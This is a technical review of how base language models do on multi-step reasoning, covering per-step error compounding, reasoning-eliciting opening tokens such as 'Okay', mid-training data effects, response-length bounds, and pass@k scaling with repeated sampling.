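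Khanal and colleagues made a geometric prediction by treating a long task as about four short ones. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, which predicts 0.758⁴, or 33%, on long tasks, but it achieved 22%. The researchers attribute such gaps to agents that persist in an early mistake.

But when the same calculation is applied to all ten models, eight did better on long tasks than predicted. DeepSeek V3 scored 85% against a prediction of 74%, and Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model scored 63% against 29%. If a medium task counts as two short ones, six models fall below the prediction and four above it. Average success was slightly higher on tasks of more than two hours than on those of 30 to 120 minutes.

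Human time is also a weak substitute for the number of steps. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while a software task of the same duration needs 15 to 25. Partial-credit scores reflect this difference. Between the shortest and longest tasks, they fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. The study is good evidence that many tuned models are less reliable on long tasks. It doesn't establish that success falls faster than pⁿ, and its setup differs too much from a base model writing out a solution to settle the question for that case.

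### More steps, harder steps and more choices

A problem can grow by adding steps of the same kind, as the running total does. Its individual steps can also become harder or give the model more options. The formula pⁿ with a constant p describes only the first kind of growth.

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) uses two puzzles to show how much the difficulty of individual steps matters. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks between three pegs, which takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In Checkers Jumping, two blocks of n pieces swap places along a row, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The model chose each move in a fresh call that gave it the best strategy and the current position, but no earlier moves. A wrong move therefore couldn't result from a long context or from earlier errors in the transcript.

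The tests used reasoning models, including OpenAI's o4-mini. On the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate never exceeded 8% at any move, even with 12 disks and 4,095 moves. In Checkers Jumping, it made almost no errors on most moves, but with 12 or more checkers of each color it got a few moves wrong more than half the time. It completed 14% of runs with 11 checkers of each color, which takes 143 moves, and none of 50 runs with 12, which takes 168. If its accuracy per move had stayed constant, the completion rate would have fallen only to about 10%.

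A few hard moves can therefore end a run even when high average accuracy suggests the model could finish it. The hard moves also differed between models, so the puzzle alone doesn't explain them. Base models may have similar weak spots, but we can't tell where from these experiments.

The effect of having more choices is harder to isolate. In the alliances puzzle, each new tie can settle the relationship between other characters, and ten characters form 45 pairs. The average response used 26 tokens per step on 5-step problems but 86 on 50-step problems. On the grid puzzle, it stayed between 30 and 37 tokens per step. A step in the alliances puzzle, as the benchmark counts it, therefore takes more work in a long problem than in a short one, so we shouldn't expect a single per-step success probability p to fit both.

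Larger synthetic school problems still use elementary arithmetic, but they require more steps, and their graphs offer more quantities that the model could calculate next, including ones it doesn't need. Zhang and colleagues didn't vary the number of steps and the number of choices separately, so their results can't show which causes the failure beyond ten operations. A version of their test that supplied the order of calculation, as the running-total task does, would help to separate the two effects.

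### Multiplication since 2023

*Faith and Fate* was an early test of how models handle multiplication as the numbers get longer. ChatGPT solved 55% of problems with two 3-digit numbers and GPT-4 solved 59%, but both fell to near zero as the numbers grew towards five digits. The same thing happened on logic puzzles that required matching houses with owners and pets, as the number of houses and attributes rose. Both were tuned chat models, and many readers would expect better results from models today.

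*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most models solve over 90% of 3-digit multiplications without writing any reasoning, but even frontier models cannot solve 5-digit ones unless they write out steps. The steep fall in accuracy has moved to larger numbers, at least for direct answers. Written reasoning helps a great deal but can be very long. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) found that models needed 5,000 to 30,000 tokens for a single calculation.

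Small models still fail on much smaller numbers. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested five models with 0.8 to about 3 billion parameters. They describe the models as base models but say that one had post-training for mathematics. The prompt contained only the sum to complete, and the models had ten tokens to answer, so the results concern direct answers rather than reasoning traces.

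Google's Gemma 4 E2B had the steepest decline of those they break down by size:

| Digits | Products of two digits | Right answers | Implied accuracy per product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 4 | 40% | 0.80 |
| 2 × 3 | 6 | 18% | 0.75 |
| 2 × 4 | 8 | 11.6% | 0.76 |
| 3 × 3 | 9 | 2.6% | 0.67 |
| 3 × 4 | 12 | 0.8% | 0.67 |

The last column treats each product of two digits as a step and ignores the additions. This is only a rough guide, since the model writes no steps. The decline is close to geometric but somewhat faster, perhaps partly because longer multiplications also involve more carrying. Bolton and colleagues found that, for nearly every problem size, accuracy fell as the number of columns with a carry rose, so multiplications with the same number of digits can differ in difficulty.

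### Inside and outside the training range

In its experiment most relevant to base models, *Faith and Fate* fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. The fine-tuned GPT-3 was no longer a base model, but its training objective was still next-token prediction. It was almost always right on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones.

When trained on written-out steps, GPT-3 was again nearly perfect within the training range but failed on problems that needed longer chains of calculation or more intermediate results at once. To see whether much longer training would teach the model the general method, the researchers went through the question-and-answer data about 60 times, at a cost of $50,000, and saw no improvement on larger problems. When GPT-3 got a new problem right, the partial calculations it needed had usually appeared more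 often in the training data than those for the problems it got wrong.

*Faith and Fate* took such results as a sign of limits in the transformer, the type of neural network behind these models. The experiment with synthetic word problems suggests that these limits are less fixed. Zhang and colleagues pretrained several more models, raising the share of problems at the upper end of the range from almost nothing to half. The more of these problems a base model was trained on, the better it did on problems beyond the range, without reinforcement learning or a different architecture.

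The evidence therefore favours a gradual decline in success within the range of problems a model has trained on, and a much steeper fall beyond it. For base models, the steep fall is better established than the gradual decline. Pass@128 was already near its maximum inside the synthetic range, so it can't show how single-sample success declined from 2 to 10 operations. Claude's results on the variables puzzle show the clearest gradual decline, but nobody outside Anthropic knows how much similar material Claude had trained on.

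An ordinary base model probably has no cutoff as sharp as ten operations. Its pretraining text includes solutions of many lengths, though very long ones are presumably rarer. Coverage will also differ between kinds of problem, such as school algebra and logic puzzles, so success could start to fall steeply at a different length for each. Mid-training on long machine-written solutions should increase those lengths, as the harder pretraining mixes did for the synthetic models.

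## What makes a base model write out its steps?

Per-step accuracy matters only once a model has begun to write steps. Given a question, a base model may instead print a bare answer, repeat the instructions or invent another question, because all of these follow questions somewhere in its training text. Wang and colleagues told Olmo-3-7B that 834 students, two-thirds of a school, take music, and asked how many students the school has. After the opening "Answer", the model wrote 1002, which is wrong, and stopped after five tokens. After the opening "Okay", it worked through the fractions for 335 tokens and reached the right number, 1251.

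### Starting and finishing

For a prompt x, the probability of a response splits exactly into the probability of its opening c and the probability of the continuation y after that opening:

p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) × p(y | x, c)

Summing over every opening and every continuation that completes a valid trace gives

P(valid | x) = Σ p(c | x) × P(valid | x, c), over all openings c

A model can fail because it rarely starts a worked solution or because it rarely finishes one correctly. Suppose one model starts a worked solution 1% of the time and gets 90% of those right, while another starts one 90% of the time and gets 1% right. Both score 0.9%. A better prompt could raise the first model's score to 90%, but it would barely help the second.

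Wang and colleagues measured both parts for Olmo-3-7B by sorting 2,000 responses to MATH-500 problems according to how they began. The prompt ended without a full stop, so most responses began with one.

| Opening | Share of responses | Right answers among them | Contribution to pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop, then a blank line | 29% | 71.6% | 20.8 points |
| Full stop, then a single line break | 56% | 24.8% | 13.9 points |
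| Anything else | 15% | 45.6% | 6.8 points |
| All responses | 100% | 41.5% | 41.5 points |

After a blank line, 95% of responses continued with "Okay", the usual first word of the reasoning traces in Olmo's mid-training data. After a single line break, the most common next words were "Answer" and "Problem", which led to a correct answer 14% and 1% of the time, respectively.

On the 340 problems where both kinds of opening occurred, responses with the blank line were correct 47 percentage points more often than those without it. This suggests that the link between the blank line and correct answers isn't just a result of the model using it more often on easy problems. When the researchers supplied the full stop and blank line on every problem, pass@1 rose to 76.6%. Olmo could already solve most of these problems, and its low score came largely from how it began its responses.

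### From worked examples to first-token branching

Researchers first made models more likely to write out their steps by giving them worked examples to imitate. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) placed a few questions with worked solutions before the question they wanted answered. This is called few-shot prompting, and it suits base models because pretraining teaches them to continue patterns. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) replaced the examples with one sentence, "Let's think step by step."

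Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Without Prompting*, used neither examples nor an instruction. They changed only how the program chose the first token:

1. The program gives the model the plain question and lists the most probable first tokens of the response, for example the top ten.
2. From each of these tokens it continues greedily, which produces ten complete responses.
3. It finds the final answer in each response. At each token of the answer, it subtracts the probability of the runner-up token from that of the top token, and it averages these gaps.
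4. It keeps the response with the largest average gap.

In the baker problem, the correct answer is 6 rolls per shelter. With invented numbers, the most probable first token might lead straight to "18", which has a probability of 0.35 against 0.30 for the runner-up, a gap of 0.05. The fourth most probable first token might be "The", which begins "The baker has 48 rolls" and leads eventually to "18 ÷ 3 = 6". Here the 6 might have a probability of 0.97 against 0.01, a gap of 0.96, so the program keeps this response. Written steps make the model more certain of its answer, so a large gap tends to indicate a worked solution. But the gap measures only certainty, and a trace with an early mistake can end in a wrong answer with an equally large gap.

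Branching can reach openings that ordinary sampling seldom produces. An opening with a probability of 1% appears once in 100 samples on average, but if it ranks among the top ten, branching can find it with only ten continuations. A branching search could still miss an opening that ranks too low. In Olmo's rankings, "Okay" averaged 542nd directly after the prompt, far below any practical cutoff. But a full stop and blank line ranked second, and after them "Okay" was the most probable next token on every problem tested. A program that branched on the first token would therefore have found this opening on its second branch.

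### How much does the prompt change the score?

Wang and colleagues also scored the same base models on MATH-500 under three prompts. Two asked for step-by-step reasoning, one with the final answer in a box and the other with a last line beginning "Answer:". The third gave four worked examples and no instruction. The table shows pass@1 when the model chose its own opening.

| Base model | Boxed answer | "Answer:" line | Four worked examples |
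|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 35.2% | 42.2% | 38.8% |
| Olmo-3-32B | 46.0% | 69.8% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.9% | 43.6% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.2% | 55.3% | 52.3% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 20.9% | 19.3% | 38.0% |

No prompt is best for every model, and the choice of prompt can change which of two models scores higher. Qwen3-14B beats Olmo-3-32B by 26 points with the boxed prompt but loses to it by 14.5 points with the "Answer:" prompt.

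Testing a model with a single prompt can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B, a base model from Meta, scored 0.5% with the "Answer:" prompt and 18.7% with four worked examples. With the "Answer:" prompt, the grading program could not find an answer in 94% of the responses, so we can infer almost nothing about the model's mathematical ability from the 0.5%.

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math base models did best when the prompt contained only the question, with no template. They suggested that this could be because the models were pretrained on text made of questions followed by answers. An unsuitable template lowers the base model's score, so the gain measured after reinforcement learning includes recovery from the template's effect. A fair comparison between a base model and its trained version therefore requires a prompt that suits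 the base model.

### A two-token opening

A more direct method is to write the first tokens of the response and let the model continue. To find a good opening without an answer key, Wang and colleagues first searched for the 20 short openings with the highest average probability under the model across 100 practice problems. They then sampled 16 continuations of each opening on 30 problems and measured how much the final answers agreed.

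The method chooses the opening that gives the lowest average entropy in the model's sampled answers. If a share p_a of the samples gives answer a, the entropy is −Σ p_a log₂ p_a, in bits. It is 0 when all 16 samples agree and 2 when they split evenly among four answers. For Olmo-3-7B, the chosen opening was the full stop and blank line followed by "Okay", which lowered the average entropy from 1.46 bits to 0.44. The method could in principle choose an opening that makes the model repeat the same mistake, but in a check on 500 openings, the chosen one scored within 1.1 points of the best.

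The next table compares pass@1 for two base models, with and without their chosen openings, and for the same models after reinforcement learning. The opening for Qwen3-14B was "Alright,".

| Model and test | Base model | Base model with opening | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B, MATH-500 | 42.2% | 77.9% | 75.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B, AIME 2024 | 12.0% | 23.3% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 72.2% | 86.6% | 86.8% |
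| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2024 | 10.1% | 30.0% | 26.6% |

On MATH-500, two tokens recover nearly all of the gain from training. On the harder AIME problems, they recover about half of Olmo's gain and all of Qwen3-14B's, but these figures are rough because they come from only 30 problems. The result also depends on the model. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) recovered 35% of the gain on AIME by making Qwen3-4B begin with "Alright".

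Swapping openings between models separates the effect of the opening from that of the continuation more cleanly. On these problems, the trained model's advantage came almost entirely from its openings. The Olmo base model scored 77.7% when it continued an opening written by its trained version. The trained version scored 43.7% when it continued an opening written by the base model, only 2 points above the base model's own 41.7%.

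The opening mostly helps models regularly solve problems they would otherwise solve only occasionally. Olmo solved 94.0% of the MATH-500 problems at least once in 16 samples (pass@16) without the opening and 95.4% with it. On AIME 2024, however, the opening raised Qwen3-14B's pass@16 from 37.9% to 61.5%, so a good start can also help a model solve hard problems that it would otherwise fail in all 16 samples.

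To test whether any disturbance at the start would have the same effect, Wang and colleagues tried five pairs of random tokens, which gave scores between 27% and 42%. Longer responses don't explain the gain either. The chosen opening raised Olmo's average length from about 4,800 to 6,700 tokens, but some other openings led to responses twice that long and scored below the model with no added opening. The effect also depended on where the word was inserted: "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph raised accuracy from 38% to about 70%, while at the start of the third to sixth it lowered accuracy to between 23% and 30%.

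Qwen2.5-Math-7B writes solutions without help, so it has little to gain from an opening. The best one tested raised its score by less than 3 points. No opening tested worked for Llama-3.1-8B. Its score stayed at or below 2% with the "Answer:" prompt, and every opening lowered its score after four worked examples.

### Why written steps help a next-token predictor

Writing out steps can work better than answering directly. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) traces this advantage to local training data, in which each document covers only a few closely related things.

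Suppose that some documents describe which crops grow in which regions, others describe which pests attack which crops, and none mentions a region and a pest together. In the north, 90% of farms grow barley. A certain beetle infests 90% of barley farms and 10% of other farms, and half of all farms in the country. How likely is a northern farm to have the beetle? The right answer combines the two kinds of document:

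0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

No training text mentions both the north and the beetle, so a model that answers directly has no basis for moving from the national figure of 0.5. A model that first writes down a crop, then predicts the beetle from that crop, makes two predictions it has learned well. If it samples the crop with the right probabilities, it will output "beetle" 82% of the time.

Prystawski and colleagues proved a version of this result for chains of related variables and tested it on small transformers trained on artificial data. Writing out the intermediate variables helped when each training sample showed only closely related variables. When each sample showed a wide range of variables together, direct answers were about as good, because the model could learn the distant relationships without intermediate steps.

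The proof is about estimating probabilities, whereas each step of a mathematical solution must be correct, not just likely. The same reasoning plausibly still applies, because textbooks contain many single steps of algebra but rarely the exact sequence a new problem needs. This explains why steps are useful, but not why a model writes them. Next-token training doesn't reward a model for choosing the more useful kind of response, so the model writes steps only as often as its training text would lead it to.

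### When worked solutions are rare

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a task whose training data the researchers controlled completely. Each problem is a row of values that are +1 or −1, and the answer is their product, called the parity. Short training examples give only the answer, while long ones multiply the values from left to right and show each running product. For −1, +1, −1, −1, the running products are −1, −1, +1, −1, and the last is the answer. It is extremely hard for neural networks to learn to produce the answer directly, but easy for them to learn to multiply by one more value.

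The researchers trained small transformers from scratch on mixtures in which a share s of the examples was long. The models came to write long responses with probability s, matching the data. These long responses were correct, while the short ones were coin flips, so the accuracy of random samples was

s + (1 − s)/2 = (1 + s)/2

With s = 0.25, 62.5% of samples end in the right answer, but only 25% contain a worked solution, and the other 37.5% are lucky guesses.

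Greedy decoding is worse still. With 50 values and s = 0.25, the model's greedy answers were no better than chance after more than 12 million training examples, even though it knew how to solve the problem. A short calculation explains why. The first token of a long response is the first value in the row. A short response is a guess, so it matches that value half the time. The chance that a response begins with the first value is therefore s + (1 − s)/2, or (1 + s)/2. Given that it does, the chances of what comes next are

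continue: 2s/(1 + s)

stop: (1 − s)/(1 + s)

The model is more likely to continue than to stop only if 2s is greater than 1 − s, so s must be above one third. The transformers switched from chance to perfect accuracy at about this threshold. At s = 0.25, the model continues with probability 0.4 and stops with probability 0.6, so greedy decoding always copies the first value and stops. It never produces the worked solution, even though that solution appears in a quarter of random samples. A model can therefore score low under greedy decoding despite having a skill that sampling would show.

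Multiplication gave a similar pattern. When worked solutions made up 10% or 25% of the training data, greedy accuracy stayed near zero, while in some runs the accuracy of random samples jumped to roughly that percentage. But a model may also fail to learn the procedure when worked solutions are rare, as happened in all three training runs with seven-digit numbers and 10% worked solutions.

Tsilivis and colleagues then fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 base model on GSM8K word problems, keeping the worked solution in only 5% of the examples. The model's responses grew longer and more accurate during training, but its accuracy levelled off below that of a model trained on all the solutions.

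Real pretraining text is messier than a mixture of two formats, and the context often indicates which kind of document the model is continuing. This may be why prompts have such large effects. Four worked examples or the word "Okay" make the context look like documents in which worked solutions are common, even if such solutions rarely follow questions in general.

### What mid-training changes

Wang and colleagues tested the link to training data by editing the data. They trained the pre-mid-training version of Olmo-3-7B on 10 billion tokens of mid-training text, a tenth of the usual amount. In one version of the text, they replaced every "okay" with "chicken". In another, they made the same replacement and also changed the label "Question:" to "Okay," in a large set of short question-and-answer documents. The table shows MATH-500 scores when the response began with a blank line and the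 given word.

| Mid-training text | Model's own opening | "Okay" | "Chicken" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.8% | 31.9% | 2.4% |
| "Okay" replaced by "chicken" | 23.3% | 38.3% | 37.2% |
| Same, with "Okay," placed before questions | 26.7% | 0.2% | 40.1% |

With the original text, "Chicken" led the model to invent a problem about chicken nuggets, but after the replacement it led the model to solve the given problem. When "Okay," had come before questions in training, the model followed it with a new question. The word's meaning therefore matters much less than the kind of text that followed it in training.

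The middle row also shows that a model can be unlikely to start a reasoning trace but still able to finish one. Removing "okay" from the text cut the chance that the model would write it after the blank line from 0.15 to about 0.0000005, but the word worked as well as before when the researchers supplied it. The model had evidently learned to associate the word with reasoning earlier, since "Okay" already improved accuracy before mid-training began.

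Instructions also depend on such associations. In a separate run, the researchers replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" throughout the mid-training text. The instruction "Think duck duck goose" then raised accuracy to 17%, compared with 6% for a model trained on the original text. It worked about as well as "Think step by step".

More mid-training helps a model complete a reasoning trace as well as start one. With "Okay" supplied as the opening, Olmo scored 31.9% after 10 billion tokens of mid-training and 75.4% after the full 100 billion. Because the opening was the same, the difference must lie in what the model wrote afterwards. Without "Okay", its score rose from 13.8% to 46.7%. In SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, reasoning traces were raised from 0.55% to 10% of the tokens in a short final stage of training. This increased the score from 19% to 25% with "Okay" and from 5% to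 10% without it.

Mid-training also affects how much a model gains from reinforcement learning. *OctoThinker* (2025) found that Llama base models, which had responded poorly to reinforcement learning, improved far more from it after mid-training on mathematical text and worked solutions. Zhang and colleagues' more tightly controlled experiments with synthetic school and zoo problems support this. With the same total compute, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on problems with 15 to 20 operations, well beyond the range covered in pretraining.

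Because of these changes, base models from 2026 differ from those released in 2022. The older models learned to write steps mainly from solutions people had published in books and on web pages, and they often needed worked examples in the prompt. Many newer ones, like Olmo 3, have also learned from machine-written traces. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* that pretraining, mid-training and supervised fine-tuning share one objective. The word "base" therefore indicates which stages a developer has completed, but not whether the model has already been trained on thousands of worked solutions.

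Some of the reasoning traces Olmo was trained on came from o4-mini, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning. When Olmo solves a problem after "Okay", it has had no reinforcement learning itself, but it has learned from the output of a model that had. Its success is good evidence that sampling can elicit skills a model already has, but weaker evidence that a model can learn those skills from ordinary human text alone.

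### Must long responses be exponentially rare?

A model that starts a worked solution might still stop too soon. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) offer a proof in *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* that the probability of a response of L tokens falls exponentially with L. They use it to argue that models need a reward for length during reinforcement learning.

Let h_i be the probability that the model ends its response at token i, given that it hasn't ended earlier. The probability that a response has exactly L tokens is

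(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − h_(L−1)) × h_L

If every h_i is at least some fixed ε > 0, each of the first L − 1 factors is at most 1 − ε, so the product is below (1 − ε)^(L−1). The algebra is correct, but how fast this bound shrinks as L grows depends entirely on ε.

According to the proof, ε exists because the model gives every token, including the stop marker, a probability above zero. That doesn't follow for responses of unlimited length, because the chance of stopping could keep shrinking towards zero. A real model has a limited context, so there are only finitely many texts it can process, and one of them must have the smallest chance of stopping. But that chance could be one in a billion, and then the bound would hardly fall over any length that people use. Top-p sampling can remove even this minimum by excluding the stop marker.

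Measured response lengths show that the bound is weak in practice. When Olmo-3-7B generated its own openings on MATH-500 in tests by Wang and colleagues, 12% of its responses reached the limit of 31,744 tokens, so ε can be at most about one in 15,000. At that value, the bound would still allow 72% of responses to pass 5,000 tokens, which is longer than Olmo's average response.

The response lengths also don't look like the result of a constant probability of stopping at each token. For Olmo, whose average length was 4,779 tokens, a constant probability would imply that only 0.13% of responses reached the limit. The actual share was about 90 times higher.

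A useful solver should almost never stop in the middle of a solution and almost always stop after the answer. Suppose a model stops with probability one in a million at each of the first 599 tokens and 0.99 at the 600th. Then 99% of its responses have exactly 600 tokens, and the lemma still holds. The parity models behaved much like this. They wrote the full row of running products as often as it appeared in the training data, so the share of long examples determined how common long responses were.

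The lemma therefore gives no reason to expect long valid traces to be rare, apart from the chance of an error at each step. But a long response doesn't necessarily contain reasoning, because a model can repeat itself until it reaches the token limit. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* reports that 6.7% of responses sampled ordinarily from the base model in its AIME tests ended in repetition.

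## How often does repeated sampling reach the right answer?

A base model that seldom starts a worked solution, or seldom finishes one correctly, may still reach the right answer if it gets enough attempts. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how much repeated attempts help by drawing 10,000 samples per problem. AlphaCode, a competitive programming system, had already used up to a million, but Brown and colleagues measured the gains across many models and several kinds of task.

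The MATH experiment used 128 problems from the collection of competition problems that MATH500 comes from. The prompt included worked examples, the temperature was 0.6, and each sample was limited to 512 tokens. Only 0.27% of samples from Pythia-160M, a base model with 160 million parameters, were correct, but the model reached the right answer at least once on 57% of the problems. On CodeContests, where a program has to pass a set of tests, the success rate of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma rose from 0.02% with one sample to 7.1% with repeated sampling. The Pythia models solved none of the 140 CodeContests problems, perhaps because their training data contained less code.

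Within a model family, the curves of pass@k against the logarithm of k were S-shaped and had similar slopes, but were shifted horizontally from one another. A weaker model therefore needed roughly a constant multiple of the samples a stronger model needed to reach the same score.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a tuned model, reached the right answer at least once on 82.9% of MATH problems with 100 samples and on 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues also tried three methods of choosing an answer without the answer key, and none gained more than a percentage point over the same range. Majority voting, for example, can't pick out a right answer that appears only a few times in 10,000 samples.

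### When base models overtake their trained versions

Yue and colleagues used pass@k to compare base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. In mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on six benchmarks, ranging from the grade-school problems of GSM8K to AIME 2024. Most of the trained versions came from SimpleRL-Zoo, a public project that used GRPO on GSM8K and MATH problems and rewarded only correct answers. The study also covered programming and visual problems, but those comparisons mostly started from instruction-tuned models.

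The researchers gave each base model the same prompt as its trained version, with no worked examples, and sampled responses of up to 16,384 tokens at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. The base models often produced badly formatted or senseless responses, but with enough samples, some were well formed. The researchers drew 1,024 samples per problem on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, two small sets of competition problems, and mostly 128 on the larger benchmarks.

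The trained versions led when k was small, but the base models overtook them as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of 272 quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. On AIME 2024, two models trained with other recipes initially led their base models by up to nearly 30 points, but the base models overtook them too.

In a separate experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems. They tested it on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500.

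| Qwen2.5-7B | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| After 150 GRPO steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Longer training raised pass@1 and lowered pass@256 on both tests. But on MATH500 at k = 256, the base model still scored slightly below the 150-step version, and it also scored below the versions trained with five other algorithms, which reached between 96.4% and 97.4%. So base models don't always overtake trained ones by k = 256. MATH500 is a poor test of whether they do, because the base model fails only 19 of the 500 problems at that k.

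Zhang and colleagues, in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found a similar pattern in newer models on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. In their main run, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 10.0% with one sample and 30.0% with 16. A separate run with 512 samples per problem gave these results:

| Model | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 128 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 10.3% | 20.8% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 52.5% | 61.6% |
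| Same, after reinforcement learning | 19.8% | 29.6% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 57.1% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 19.8% | 27.3% | 38.6% | 50.2% | 58.1% | 68.3% |
| Same, after reinforcement learning | 28.3% | 42.6% | 50.1% | 57.4% | 60.6% | 66.8% |

The smaller base model caught up only at 256 samples, and the larger one moved slightly ahead between 128 and 256. Going from 128 to 256 samples still added 9 or 10 points to each base model's score, so neither score was close to leveling off.

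Whether a base model catches up with its trained version, and after how many samples, depends on the task and the size of the model. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-7B caught up on AIME 2024 at 64 samples per problem, but the 32-billion-parameter base model never did within the range tested. On zebra puzzles, where clues determine who lives in which house, both trained models stayed ahead. Cheng and colleagues suggest that such puzzles are rarer in pretraining text than mathematics is.

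Pass@k also depends on the sampling settings. Training makes a model's responses less varied, and Cheng and colleagues improved their trained models' pass@k at large k by raising the temperature or top-p. Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature until its next-token choices were about as uncertain as the base model's. Its scores improved slightly, but the base model still overtook it at large k. They conclude that reinforcement learning makes existing solutions more frequent without adding new ones. That conclusion depends partly on what a right answer at large k shows about a model's reasoning.

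### From one problem to a benchmark

If each sample solves a problem with probability p, then k independent samples all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. When p is small, reducing this chance of failure to δ takes about ln(1/δ)/p samples. For a 5% chance of failure, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so a problem with a success rate of 1% needs about 300 samples, and one with a rate of 0.01% needs about 30,000. Doubling k squares the chance of failure, so at a 1% success rate, going from 300 to 600 samples lowers it from 5% to about 0.25%.

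Benchmark scores improve much more slowly than this. If Qwen3-4B-Base had the same 10.3% success rate on every AIME problem, its pass@16 would be 82%, not 31%. Its correct samples must come mostly from a minority of the problems, and its success rates on most of the others must be far lower.

Three problems are enough to produce a similar curve. Suppose that a model's success rates on them are 50%, 1% and 0.01%.

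| Samples | 50% problem | 1% problem | 0.01% problem | Average pass@k | −ln(average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% | 0.01% | 17.0% | 1.77 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 9.6% | 0.1% | 36.5% | 1.01 |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 1.0% | 54.8% | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 9.5% | 69.8% | 0.36 |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 87.7% | 0.13 |

The failure rate on each problem falls exponentially with the number of samples, k, but the average success rate across problems rises by only 15 to 20 percentage points with each tenfold increase in k. Up to k = 1,000, each tenfold increase multiplies −ln(average success rate) by 0.57 to 0.60. Because this factor is nearly constant, −ln(average success rate) follows a power law, roughly proportional to k^−0.23.

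Brown and colleagues had fitted power laws of this kind to their measured curves, with mostly good results. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained where these power laws come from in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. Using the Pythia results on MATH, they confirmed that −ln(pass@k) falls exponentially on each problem even though the benchmark average follows a power law. When pass@k is close to 1, −ln(pass@k) is almost the same as the failure rate.

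Their explanation turns on how many problems have very small success rates. Suppose that the density of problems with success rate p is C × p^(b−1) near zero, where C and b are positive constants. For small p, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp), so when k is large the average failure rate is about

∫ C p^(b−1) e^(−kp) dp = C Γ(b) k^(−b)

where Γ(b), the gamma function, is a fixed number for any given b. After k samples, the unsolved problems are mostly those with success rates below about 1/k. If b = 0.5, the share of problems below a small threshold is proportional to the square root of that threshold, so it takes four times as many samples to halve the share still unsolved. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions: if the average follows a power law, the success rates must be distributed in this way near zero.

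A real benchmark has a limited number of problems, so the power law can't continue indefinitely. Once only the hardest solvable problem remains, the average failure rate also falls exponentially, down to the share of problems that the model can never solve. This begins to happen in the three-problem example at 10,000 samples, where −ln(average) drops by a factor of 0.36.

A steady rise in the average can therefore be misleading about any single problem. On the problem with a 1% success rate, nearly all the progress happens between 10 and 1,000 samples. The later gains in the average come from a problem that the model solves once in 10,000 attempts.

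### Right answers by guessing

A success rate that low could reflect luck rather than reasoning. In *Keep Guessing?*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the samples that Brown and colleagues had drawn on MATH. For comparison, they submitted the same k guesses for every test problem, using the k most common answers in MATH's training problems.

This list beat all the Pythia models. With 1,000 guesses, it contained the right answer to 73% of the problems, while Pythia-160M reached 57% with 10,000 samples. The 57% score is therefore not evidence that such a small model can reason about competition mathematics. Yona and colleagues read ten right answers from Pythia-12B, a much larger model, and found wrong reasoning in nine of them.

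The list has one advantage over a model, which is that it never repeats an answer, but stronger models still solve more problems. With 1,000 samples, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a tuned model, solved 97% of the problems, 24 points more than guessing from the list alone. Ten samples from the model followed by 990 guesses from the list solved 91%, so ten samples were enough to gain 18 of those 24 points.

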